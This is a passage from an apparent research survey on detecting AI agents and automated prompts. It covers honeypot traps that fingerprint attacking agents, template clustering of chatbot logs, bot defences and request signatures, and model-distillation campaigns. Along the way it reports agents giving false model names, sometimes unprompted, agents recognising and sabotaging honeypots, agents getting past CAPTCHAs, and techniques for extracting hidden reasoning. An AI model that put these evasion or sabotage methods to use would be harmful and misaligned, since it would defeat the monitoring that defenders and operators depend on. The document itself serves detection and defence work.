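Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the visitor has to supply something a gate. They define its discriminative power, δ, using total variation distance (TV), the measure of how far two distributions differ:

δ = average of TV(what agent A supplies, what agent B supplies),

taken over all pairs of different agents. A gate that every agent answers in the same way has a δ of 0. If no two agents ever give the same answer, δ is 1 and a single answer is enough to identify the agent. A request for a web page's front page would have a low δ, and a request for a paragraph of prose should have a higher one.

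An average can hide a pair of agents that the gate fails to separate. Fifteen models make 105 pairs. If 104 pairs never overlap and the two models in the remaining pair write identically, δ is 104/105, or 0.99, but a classifier still has to guess between those two. This is a particular concern for closely related models. GLM-5.3, which had a smaller model from the same family on the list of candidates, was the hardest of the 15 models to identify from writing, at 21%.

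Nobody can calculate δ exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate the TV between human and machine prompts, so Pasquini and colleagues estimate it by trial. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap, several agents attack it, and a separate AI judge tries to sort the unlabeled recordings by attacker. The researchers also ask the attacking agents afterwards whether they suspected a honeypot. Another agent then uses all this to revise the trap.

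### Where the 90% comes from

The researchers tested 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses, on tasks such as collecting passwords or gaining a way back into the system. They identified the model in two ways.

Believing the name an agent gives is the simpler way to identify it, but agents are unreliable about this even when nobody has told them to lie. In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false name, usually a retired model's. In one run, Grok 4.6 opened sessions under 69 different spellings and names. The first name given was correct 76% of the time. Taking the first name that was not a placeholder or on a list of commonly borrowed names raised that to 89%.

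The other way uses the agent's writing. A program counts sequences of two to five characters in everything the agent wrote, giving more weight to those that are rare in other texts. It averages the counts over the whole run, compares the result with a stored average for each known model, and picks the model with the closest match.

| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
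| Writing only | 36–45% | 51–54% |
| Declared name, or writing if there was no valid name | 90–91% | 92% |

The ranges cover three tests: one under familiar conditions, one on a type of task missing from the stored examples, and one with a harness missing from them. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so writing carries information about the model. But it added only two or three points to the accuracy from names alone. The headline figure of about 90% is mostly because agents usually gave their real names when a form required one.

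Evidence other than prose may identify the model behind an agent more reliably. Pasquini and colleagues cite Trace, a system that identified an agent's model family in 98% of sessions from the commands it typed on a honeypot. That was an easier test, with seven candidate models, one from each family, and a single scenario.

### Identifying the harness

The wording of the texts turned out to reveal little about the harness, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate trap that relies on how the software behaves. It imitates a system for updating a group of remote computers, and it has three main tests:

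- The trap leaks three fake credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide text that looks like a secret before the model reads it, and each has its own rules for what to hide. The credential that the agent then uses shows which ones it was able to read.
- The server takes 150 seconds to answer one request. Harnesses lose patience at different times, and some let the model move on while the request is still open.
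- The agent needs to check several computers, and each check takes a second or two. Some harnesses send the checks together and others wait for each one to finish.

The researchers wrote the rules beforehand, using the source code of about twenty harnesses. On attacks run with four of those harnesses, the rules identified the right one 92% of the time. In three of the six mistakes, the model's own behavior, such as sending one request at a time, disguised the harness. The other three occurred in very short sessions.

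One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the rules may partly reflect that model's habits. Claude Code also had the best result, at 96%, compared with an average of 89% for the other three.

None of these tests depends on wording, so an attacker can't hide a harness by rewriting the agent's text. But changing the harness's time limits or its rules for hiding secrets could work.

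### When the agent hides its name

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to lie about its identity. Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models on the A2A trap, ordering each to keep its identity secret and give one of three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs.

| Evidence | No order to lie | Ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
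| Writing | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name if it is on the list of known models, otherwise writing | 100% | 79% |

The order to lie barely changed the accuracy based on writing. These figures are much higher than the 51–54% in the main test, but they cover only six models and one task, and the stored examples included every model, harness and task involved.

The rule in the last row would accept an agent that falsely gave a name from the list of 15, without checking its writing. The rule could reject the three false names because they all belonged to real models outside the list. A defender could compare the name with the writing every time, but would then have to decide which to trust when they don't match.

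The agents also had orders to hide only their names. An attacker could have a second model rewrite each text, or use a program like the one Rivera Soto and colleagues built to imitate particular people's writing. The classifier might then identify the second model or fail to identify any author.

### A closed list of candidates

The writing classifier always picks the closest match among the models it knows, so it attributes attacks from any other model to one of these. Adding a new model takes only a few sample attacks. If a fifth of real attackers used models outside the list, the classifier could identify the right model for at most 80% of them, even if it never confused the models on the list. A cut-off for poor matches would allow the result "none of these", but would also reject some correct matches.

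A person who filled in the forms by hand would also be labeled with the name of an AI model. Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the 90% measures how accurately models were told apart, not how often people or scripts would be mistaken for AI.

Agents can declare names that are not on the list of those tested. In a small live deployment, the trap identified one agent as DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness called DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the tests. In a live attack, however, the defender usually cannot check whether the agent's answer is true.

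### Agents that resist injected instructions

The LLM Agent Honeypot and Mantis both rely on agents obeying text they find on a server. Developers train models not to do this, because the same weakness lets criminals hijack honest users' agents. Training that better protects those users therefore also makes attacking agents harder to trap.

Pasquini and colleagues tested both methods on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GLM and DeepSeek. The agents gave their own model name in 14 of 15 runs when the server required a model name to open a session, but in none of 30 runs when the server requested it through a published injection. That injection was the "important message" type, which Reworr and Volkov had found most effective in 2024.

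The injection also alerted the agents. The researchers left out runs in which an agent had looked up the test machine's network name, which contained the word "trap". In all 21 remaining injection runs, the agent recognised the injection during the attack, and in 12 it then called the server a honeypot or trap. No agent treated the required name as hostile while attacking.

The injections did lead agents to contact the listed address 27 times, with empty messages or made-up names. A defender who only wants to know whether an AI agent is present could use that. The experiment also doesn't show that Mantis would fail today, because the test used a standard, untuned text, while Mantis waits until the agent has broken into a decoy and fits its instructions to the attack.

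### Agents that recognise honeypots

An attacker can also teach an agent what honeypots look like. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built an attacking agent and ran it with three open models on eleven network layouts, twelve times each. The layouts contained various combinations of a real SSH server, the Cowrie honeypot and decoys of industrial equipment. One version of the agent received only the raw results of its probes. The other used the same tools, but its prompt also explained known signs of a honeypot.

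| Decoy | Recognised without the clues | Recognised with the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page of an industrial controller | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (over 99%) |
| Other industrial services | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

The overall average rose from 19% to 97%, but the agents already did well on Cowrie without any help. They noticed, for example, that it accepted nonsensical usernames and passwords. The LLM Agent Honeypot was a customised Cowrie, so some agents may have recognised it and left, although Reworr and Volkov's changes could have helped to disguise it.

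The clues described these particular decoys, so the 97% shows that an agent can apply a checklist, not that it would recognise an unfamiliar trap. Cordeiro and colleagues found only one false alarm in 142 verdicts on the real SSH server, compared with seven without the clues. But the experiment included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on that part.

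An agent that recognises a honeypot may sabotage it instead of leaving. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker freeze one of the decoys or change the data that another displays, and they reported these to the maintainers before publishing. When the agent with the clues had flagged a decoy and could choose whether to sabotage it, it did so 99% of the time. The honeypot's owner may therefore end up with no records or false ones.

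Pasquini and colleagues expect their traps to become less effective as attackers learn about them, so they automated the design of new ones. An attacker could tell an agent to avoid any service that requires a written explanation. But real companies also require one before releasing credentials, so the agent would also skip some of the servers it was looking for.

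## Automated prompts in the logs of chat services and websites

Unlike a honeypot's records, a chat service's log contains every user's messages, most of them innocent. An operator can look for automated traffic by checking for repeated wording or identifying the software that sent each message. Companies that run legitimate bots can also help by having each bot prove who owns it.

### Finding templates in a chat log

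In *LPDetective* (2025), Luo, Shen and Wu ran Bing's existing bot-detection rules on a random sample of 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot on one day in March 2024. The rules labelled 33,294 of them (28.2%) as automated.

Luo and colleagues assume that anyone can use the service without logging in. A script can then use its computing power for free, and change its network address whenever the service blocks it. Their method looks for something a script is less likely to change, which is the template it fills in:

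1. Group the messages by sender. Without accounts to go by, the method uses a fingerprint made of technical details about each user's software.
2. Compare every pair of messages in a group by edit distance, the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Divide by the length of the longer message, so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.
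3. Cluster the messages. Each starts alone, and the program keeps merging the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their two least similar messages. It stops when that distance passes a cut-off, which works best at about 0.05.
4. Extract a template from each cluster by keeping the text that its messages share and putting a wildcard where they differ.
5. Match new messages against the stored templates. Each match adds to a risk score, and the service can refuse a message whose score reaches 1.

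One cluster in the Bing log consists of requests that begin "When you are an amazon seller" and ask about an advertising campaign for a product. Three of them share their first 73 characters and then name different products: "Bingo G", "Pet U S" and "Lucky C". Changing any of these names into another takes six character replacements, because the only character they share in the same position is a space. Each message is 80 characters long, so the distance between any two is 6/80, or 0.075. The template is the shared 73 characters followed by a wildcard, so it matches the same request for any other product.

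On the Bing messages, the method caught 93.4% of those that the rules had labelled as bots, and 94.6% of its flags were correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.946 × 0.934 / (0.946 + 0.934) = 94.0%.

The best of seven trained text classifiers scored 86.5% and took 52 seconds per thousand messages, compared with 0.3 seconds for the templates. These rates imply that the method flags about 2% of human messages. That is tolerable when bots send more than a quarter of the traffic, but most flags would be wrong on a service where bots were rare.

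Luo and colleagues also tested the method on samples from two collections of ChatGPT conversations, WildChat and ChatLog. Engineers labelled the samples by hand and judged 15.8% of the 15,783 WildChat messages and 14.0% of the 28,412 ChatLog messages to be automated. The method's F1 score was 93.1% on WildChat and 94.7% on ChatLog.

### How far to trust the numbers

The rules that Luo and colleagues list are based on network addresses, mouse movements and signs that a browser is misidentifying itself, rather than on the text of messages. The Bing result is therefore better evidence than it might look, because the templates match labels that came from a different kind of clue. But any bot that the rules missed is labeled human, so the true share could be higher than 28.2%, and the method is marked wrong when it catches such a bot. The templates and labels also aren't fully independent, because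 the grouping step uses technical fingerprints too, and without that step F1 falls to 85.5%.

The engineers' hand labels agreed closely, but the engineers probably relied on repeated wording, which the method also detects. Both the engineers and the method could therefore have missed a script that varied its wording.

People may have written some of the prompts attributed to bots. One of the ten most common templates contains "Not answered", "Not flagged" and a score, which looks like text a student copied with a question from an online quiz page. Another asks for an answer in points with a conclusion and a "way forward", and could easily come from people preparing for the same exam.

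Some of the paper's results are also hard to reconcile with its cut-off of 0.05. The three Amazon messages should not be in one cluster, because messages of that length could differ by only four characters. Nine of the ten most common templates have an average distance above 0.05, which can't happen if the clustering worked as described. Perhaps Luo and colleagues used a looser cut-off for these examples. With a cut-off of 0.1, F1 drops to 88.7%.

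The coverage is also puzzling. The ten templates together match 2,436 messages, about 7% of those labelled as bots, and no other template can match more than 44. Catching 93% of the messages labelled as bots would therefore take over 650 more templates, but the percentages in the paper's breakdown by language fit a total of only 262 templates. The match counts may come from a smaller sample, such as the fifth of the messages set aside for testing.

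That fifth was selected at random from the same day, so a script that sent a hundred messages would usually appear in both the training and test data. An operator has to catch scripts that first appear later, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be slow to identify new patterns.

Even if 28.2% is about right, it covers only one day on one free service and provides little information about attacks. The most common template, with 1,319 messages, is a request for example sentences and a translation into modern Chinese. Others are requests to shorten paragraphs, rewrite articles or describe photographs of fabric. Most of these messages seem to come from people building small products on computing power that Microsoft was paying for.

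### When a model rewords every message

If the Amazon seller's script had a language model reword each request before sending it, one might become "I sell Bingo G on Amazon. How should I set up the ads?" and another "Plan a pay-per-click campaign for my Amazon listing, Lucky C." These are much the same request, but more than half of their characters differ, so the clustering step would put them in separate clusters. A cut-off loose enough to join them would also join many unrelated messages. In the paper's tests, F1 had already fallen to 76.2% at a cut-off of 0.3.

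Luo and colleagues claim that their method resists attempts to disguise a template, but they didn't test it on reworded messages. The sender needs an extra model call to reword each message, though a small model can reword a one-line request very cheaply.

An operator could instead cluster messages by meaning, but similar meaning is much weaker evidence of a script than 73 identical characters. Different people ask for the same things, especially the evening before homework is due.

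Even when a model rewords an automated prompt, some wording may stay the same because the script depends on it. The most common template in the Bing log specifies an answer in JSON, a format that other software can read, with particular field names. A program that reads thousands of answers depends on those names staying the same. A filter could search for unusual field names, but they would appear in honest developers' scripts as well as spammers' scripts.

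Otherwise the operator has only evidence about the sender, such as when the messages arrive, which network they come from and what software sends them. The grouping step already depends on this kind of evidence. If a sender spreads its requests over many apparently unrelated users, as campaigns to copy a model do with coordinated accounts, each group may contain too few messages to compare.

### Newer figures

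AI agents were rare in March 2024 and are now common, so the share of automated prompts has probably grown. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of automated prompts across a major chat service, and the available figures measure other things.

The best-known figure, from Cloudflare, is that bots make about 57% of requests for HTML, the code of web pages, according to PitchBook (2026). It includes search engines' crawlers and doesn't count prompts. A share of requests is also very different from a share of visitors. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says a person might look at five websites before buying something while an AI service might look at 5,000, and he calls the data a little "messy", according to InfoCom's *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online* (2026). In an analysis by the security firm HUMAN Security, described in *Agents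 Surf the AI-Written Web*, AI-driven web traffic nearly tripled during 2025, but agents still accounted for a tiny percentage of all traffic.

*AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that agents use roughly five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. But an agent typically resends its whole history at every step, and the provider can reuse (or "cache") its earlier work on that history. PPC Land reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens are cached. Excluding those tokens, agents would use at most about 0.75 tokens for every token used by people. The ratio would be somewhat higher if some of people's tokens are also cached and were excluded too.

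OpenRouter has also released figures based on request counts. According to SaaStr, 55% of requests to one family of models offered the model tools, and 46% of the family's responses ended in a tool call. A request with tools often comes from an agent, but it can also come from a person chatting in an app with web search, and some automated requests, such as those from a script that translates support tickets, need no tools.

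Agents' share of use varies widely between groups of users. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports a comparison of ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individuals, 63% for outside organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. According to Fortune (2026), the payments company Stripe says that agents send 70% of the commands for reaching its data through an API, the interface a company provides for other people's software.

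None of these figures separates the text an agent writes from the text it passes on. One instruction typed by a person can lead an agent to send fifty requests, each containing that instruction, the agent's own notes and the contents of several files.

### Nine defended websites

Many chat services are also websites, and can use the same defences against bots as an online shop or newspaper. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well these defences stop AI agents. They built nine websites with different protections and one with none, then sent twelve tools to each. Three were simple scrapers, which download pages without a browser, three were programs that control a real browser through a fixed script, and six were AI agents. To succeed, most of the tools had to fill in a form and copy a code that changed with every visit.

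Counting different models and settings separately, there were 16 versions of the agents:

| Defence | Scrapers stopped (of 3) | Scripted browsers stopped (of 3) | Agent versions stopped (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocking software by the name it gives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background scoring of visitors | 3 | 0 | 6 |
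| Prosopo, a challenge that the visitor has to complete | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Anubis, a calculation that the browser has to do | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's background check of the browser | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis together | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and Cloudflare's blocking together | 3 | 3 | 6 |

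Scrapers can't run the code in a web page, so they fail any test that needs it. Scripted browsers can run the code but aren't written to handle an unexpected challenge. An agent can look at the challenge, work out what it requires and click. Prosopo stopped the most agents, although two of its twelve successes were timeouts. Adding three other defences to it stopped no more agents.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, got past every defence with both models that Fayolle and colleagues tried. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, did the same with one of its two models. The models were from 2025, and newer ones are unlikely to do worse on the challenges.

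Cloudflare's free blocking let the scrapers through even though they openly identified themselves by name. Fayolle and colleagues found that it blocked only traffic from known data centres, and the scrapers were running from university addresses with a good reputation. A script on rented servers might have been blocked.

Several agents have a "stealth" mode meant to avoid detection, but it sometimes made them easier to detect. Google's reCAPTCHA accepted the ordinary versions of Crawl4AI and BrowserUse and blocked their stealth versions. In stealth mode, Crawl4AI changed details of its browser in ways that were inconsistent with each other. BrowserUse connected from data-centre IP addresses with a bad reputation, though its normal cloud service uses addresses that look like home internet connections.

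### Three layers of fingerprint

An agent that gets past a challenge still leaves traces. Fayolle and colleagues recorded three layers of them:

- The network address shows which provider the visitor is connecting through, and whether it belongs to a data centre.
- The opening message of an encrypted connection lists the encryption methods that the visitor's software supports. The list varies between programs, and a tool called JA4 condenses it into a short code.
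- The browser reveals its version, screen size, number of processor cores, permissions and other settings.

They then trained a classifier to identify which tool made each visit, or whether a human did. They excluded the scrapers, which have no browser to examine.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Network address and encrypted connection | 80.6% |
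| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three layers | 99.3% |

Agents that run in a company's cloud were the easiest to identify. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and no other tool in the study had that screen size. Agents on a user's own computer use that computer's network address and often its copy of Chrome, so only the browser's settings reliably distinguished them from a person.

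The 99.3% comes from a small, controlled experiment. All the human visits came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers. The tools visited repeatedly with nearly the same settings, so most visits in the test set closely resembled some in the training set. Real visitors use thousands of combinations of devices and browsers, and the experiment didn't measure how many of them the classifier would mistake for bots. The agents running locally are the best test because they used the same computers and network as the human visitors, and the classifier could still distinguish the agents from the humans.

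A fingerprint also identifies only the sender, so someone who pastes a chatbot's text into an ordinary browser will look like any other person. Developers who reach a model through an API often use no browser, and knowing that their traffic is automated doesn't help show whether an AI wrote the input, because APIs are made for software to use.

### Requests with a signature

ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can check where they come from, but Turnstile still kept it waiting on the verification page until it stopped or tried to get around the page.

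Several companies are trying to turn such signatures into a standard called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it would work. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the address of the published key in each one. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the name a bot gives for itself but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

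Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. In early September 2026, their proposal was a working draft, not yet a standard, at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. That version expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

A valid signature shows that somebody who holds the key published at a certain address signed the request. A website can then reject impostors, recognise the same agent from one visit to the next, and limit how many requests it makes, even if the agent's network address changes.

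The draft requires the signature to cover the website's name or the full address of the page, and the times at which the signature was created and expires. It doesn't have to cover the body of the request, where software usually puts a prompt to a chat service. Anyone who obtained a request signed only for the website's name could therefore attach the signature to a different prompt and send it to the same service until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and an agent can choose to include a digest of the body in the signature. Even with the digest, the signature would show that the agent had sent the prompt, not who or what had written it.

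A signature doesn't show good intent either. An attacker can register a web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If a website blocks that address, the attacker can register another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A companion IETF draft lets an agent publish a card with its purpose and expected number of requests, but the agent's operator fills it in.

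A harmful request can also carry an honest operator's signature. A customer may give the operator's agent a malicious task, or a prompt injection may hijack the agent during an innocent one. The signature would be valid in both cases. The website could at least use it to identify the operator and complain, and the operator may have records of who gave the agent its task.

### Visitors who don't sign

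People's browsers don't sign requests under this scheme, and plenty of harmless software doesn't either. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is a person or a program. The draft lets a website refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but a person using an ordinary browser can't provide one.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 requests, 430 from people and 570 from bots, and the bots sign 500 of theirs. If the website refused all unsigned requests, it would block 430 requests from people to stop 70 from bots. It could make better use of signatures by setting aside the 500 signed requests and using challenges and fingerprinting only on the rest. Those checks can still mistake people for bots, and the bots that don't sign will include most of those trying to hide.

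A website could require everyone to sign their requests, but a key that belonged to one person would let websites track that person. Meunier and Major therefore advise tying keys to a company or a role, and say the protocol should not be used for agents that are meant to stay anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system for such agents that lets a website admit selected bots and limit their requests without linking any request to a particular sender.

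## Company and government reports of campaigns to copy models

Several AI companies have been accused of sending automated prompts to a rival's model to copy its abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all published accounts of such campaigns in 2026. These accounts are the best evidence of how operators find coordinated prompts in practice, though much of this evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse.

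### Why copying takes so many prompts

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. Developers often distil models with permission. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert calls the technique an industry standard and distinguishes it from jailbreaking, hacking and disguising one's identity.

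Distillation is adversarial when the developer does not have permission from the teacher's owner. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered the campaigns they found a breach of contract, because the aim was to train competing models. Since the breach depends on what the customer does with the answer, the same prompt can be legitimate from one customer and a breach from another.

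Each answer shows the student model how to handle one situation. To learn debugging, it needs examples from many programs with many kinds of fault, and each example takes another prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer can collect. The developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Writing a million different prompts by hand is impractical, so the developer usually has to use a program that fills in templates or have another model write the prompts.

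Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two main uses for the answers. Some developers train the student model on them directly. Others have the teacher model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The teacher can also score the student's work against a list of criteria. These scoring requests might look much like a school's request for help with marking essays.

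Anthropic's approximate example of a distillation prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete reasoning. Even sending this prompt ten thousand times could be innocent, because a company that sells an analytics tool might put the same instruction before every customer's question. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

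### Three campaigns against Claude

Anthropic published its account on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
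| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

A person making one exchange a minute, day and night, would need almost 25 years to match MiniMax's total. But the three campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts, which one programmer with a coding agent could reach without trying to copy anything. The exchanges were spread unevenly, since Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged more than 3,000 exchanges each.

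The total of 16 million could be too low, because it leaves out any campaign that Anthropic missed, or too high, because it may include requests from unrelated customers who shared an account with a distiller. Other companies have described smaller campaigns. Google reported one with more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

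### Evidence from the whole campaign

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, and its 150,000 exchanges would be easy to overlook on a large service. Anthropic says the accounts were detectable because they sent requests in identical patterns, at coordinated times, and shared payment methods. It thinks the operators were spreading the load across accounts, which would make the operation faster, more reliable and harder to detect.

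The table below lists this and other evidence that Anthropic describes. It also includes heavy use by a new account, a warning sign from a US government advisory, and requests for hidden reasoning, which both Anthropic and OpenAI look for. The last column gives a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Sign of distillation | What the operator has to examine | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
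| Variations on one prompt, repeated thousands of times | Prompts from many accounts | An app adds the same instructions to every request |
| Requests concentrated on one ability | The history of a group of accounts | A company uses the model for only one job |
| Shared payment methods | Billing records | An employer pays for many staff |
| Synchronised timing | Request times across accounts | Scheduled jobs all start on the hour |
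| Matching network addresses or request metadata | Connection records | Customers share an office or a reseller |
| Maximum use as soon as an account opens | Sign-up and usage records | A start-up moves over from another provider |
| Requests to reveal hidden reasoning | One prompt | A developer is trying to find a fault in an app |

An operator reading a single prompt could find only the last of these. Template clustering, as in the Bing study, could find repeated wording, but the operator first has to decide which accounts to compare. Payment and connection records help with that decision, and they still work if another model rewords every prompt.

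Several weak signs together can make a strong case. Suppose that 1 in 100 innocent groups of accounts shares a payment method, 1 in 100 has synchronised timing and 1 in 100 sends nearly identical prompts. If these signs were independent, only one innocent group in a million would show all three. The true rate could be far higher, because the signs often have the same cause. For example, a company may pay for its staff's accounts with one card and run the same scheduled job on each. Anthropic has not published an error rate for this kind of evidence, or said how many suspicious groups it investigated and cleared.

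OpenAI looks for similar behaviour. According to Semafor, it uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. These signs concern what the customer is doing, so an operator can check for them without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the prompts.

### How the distillers adapted

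Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax wanted answers from the better model and wasn't trying to avoid detection, but the switch shows how quickly someone who controls automated traffic can redirect it. A sudden switch by thousands of accounts might help the model's operator link them, although many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

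Other changes made the campaigns harder to stop. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Accounts with such mixed traffic take many more prompts to identify, as do accounts shared by a company's staff and software. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

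In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and intermediaries whose systems automatically obscure customer information. They also report that distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

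When one route to a model is blocked, distillers' software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud company that also offers the model. Each company then has records of only part of the campaign. The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their records. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

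People may have written some of the prompts in these campaigns. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, or fewer than six requests per account per day. The sending was automated, but people presumably typed many of the requests, so even a perfect detector of machine-written text would have let those through. The customers may not have known that their requests were going to Claude.

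Copying a model from purchased conversations leaves even less to detect. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers who buy chat logs from outside services that use American models. The conversations came from legitimate users and the buyer never prompts the teacher, so even a perfectly accurate filter on the teacher's inputs can't stop this. The teacher's owner would have to find out that a service was selling its logs and cut off its access.

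### The July campaign against OpenAI

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies often hide this reasoning from customers, partly because it is valuable training data. When a model fixes a program, its answer may give only the corrected line of code, while the reasoning shows how the model found the fault.

Moonshot had already tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a late phase of the campaign that Anthropic described in February. OpenAI faced a similar effort in July 2026, which it described on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI sends its models' hidden reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another and tried to get a model there to write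 it out. They didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

OpenAI says the activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed more than 4,000 users sending 16,000 requests with a pattern typical of extraction. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation connected more than 15,000 users to related prompts. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted this group by 28 July.

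The 16,000 requests average about four per user. Four prompts would give a writing-style detector very little evidence, and ordinary rate limits wouldn't stop someone who sent so few. But these prompts had an unusual purpose and a shared pattern, so OpenAI could use the pattern to look for the accounts behind it. Finding accounts this way would be much harder if the prompts were ordinary questions about data analysis.

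OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of the attempts succeeded, and described the activity as "not necessarily successful". There is better evidence that the method could work. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and recovered hidden reasoning by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, and OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. The research supports OpenAI's account of the method, but doesn't show who was behind the July campaign.

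### Anthropic's 90 to 99%

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company's claim that the number is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure does not measure changes in how many ordinary answers distillers collect or in how well their models perform.

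The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts moving reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans customers who keep trying or limits their usage. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, even when Claude produces no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

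Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 90 to 99% figure. The company can only count the stolen reasoning it recognises, so if some distillers found a method it couldn't recognise, its count would fall even though they were still collecting data. Clubic notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for its classifier. If that is the share of innocent requests blocked by mistake, it would mean fewer than 10,000 out of every ten million, and some of those customers could be charged for a request that got no answer. The share of blocked requests that are actual distillation attempts also depends on how common such attempts are, which outsiders don't know. The classifier's rate doesn't cover mistaken account bans. Some developers who did nothing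 wrong also had to change their software to work with the new restrictions.

Anthropic may be careful about which customers it blocks, because a mistaken ban costs it money. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But it also has a strong interest in protecting its model from competitors and could decide that losing some innocent customers is worthwhile.

### OpenAI's test of extraction

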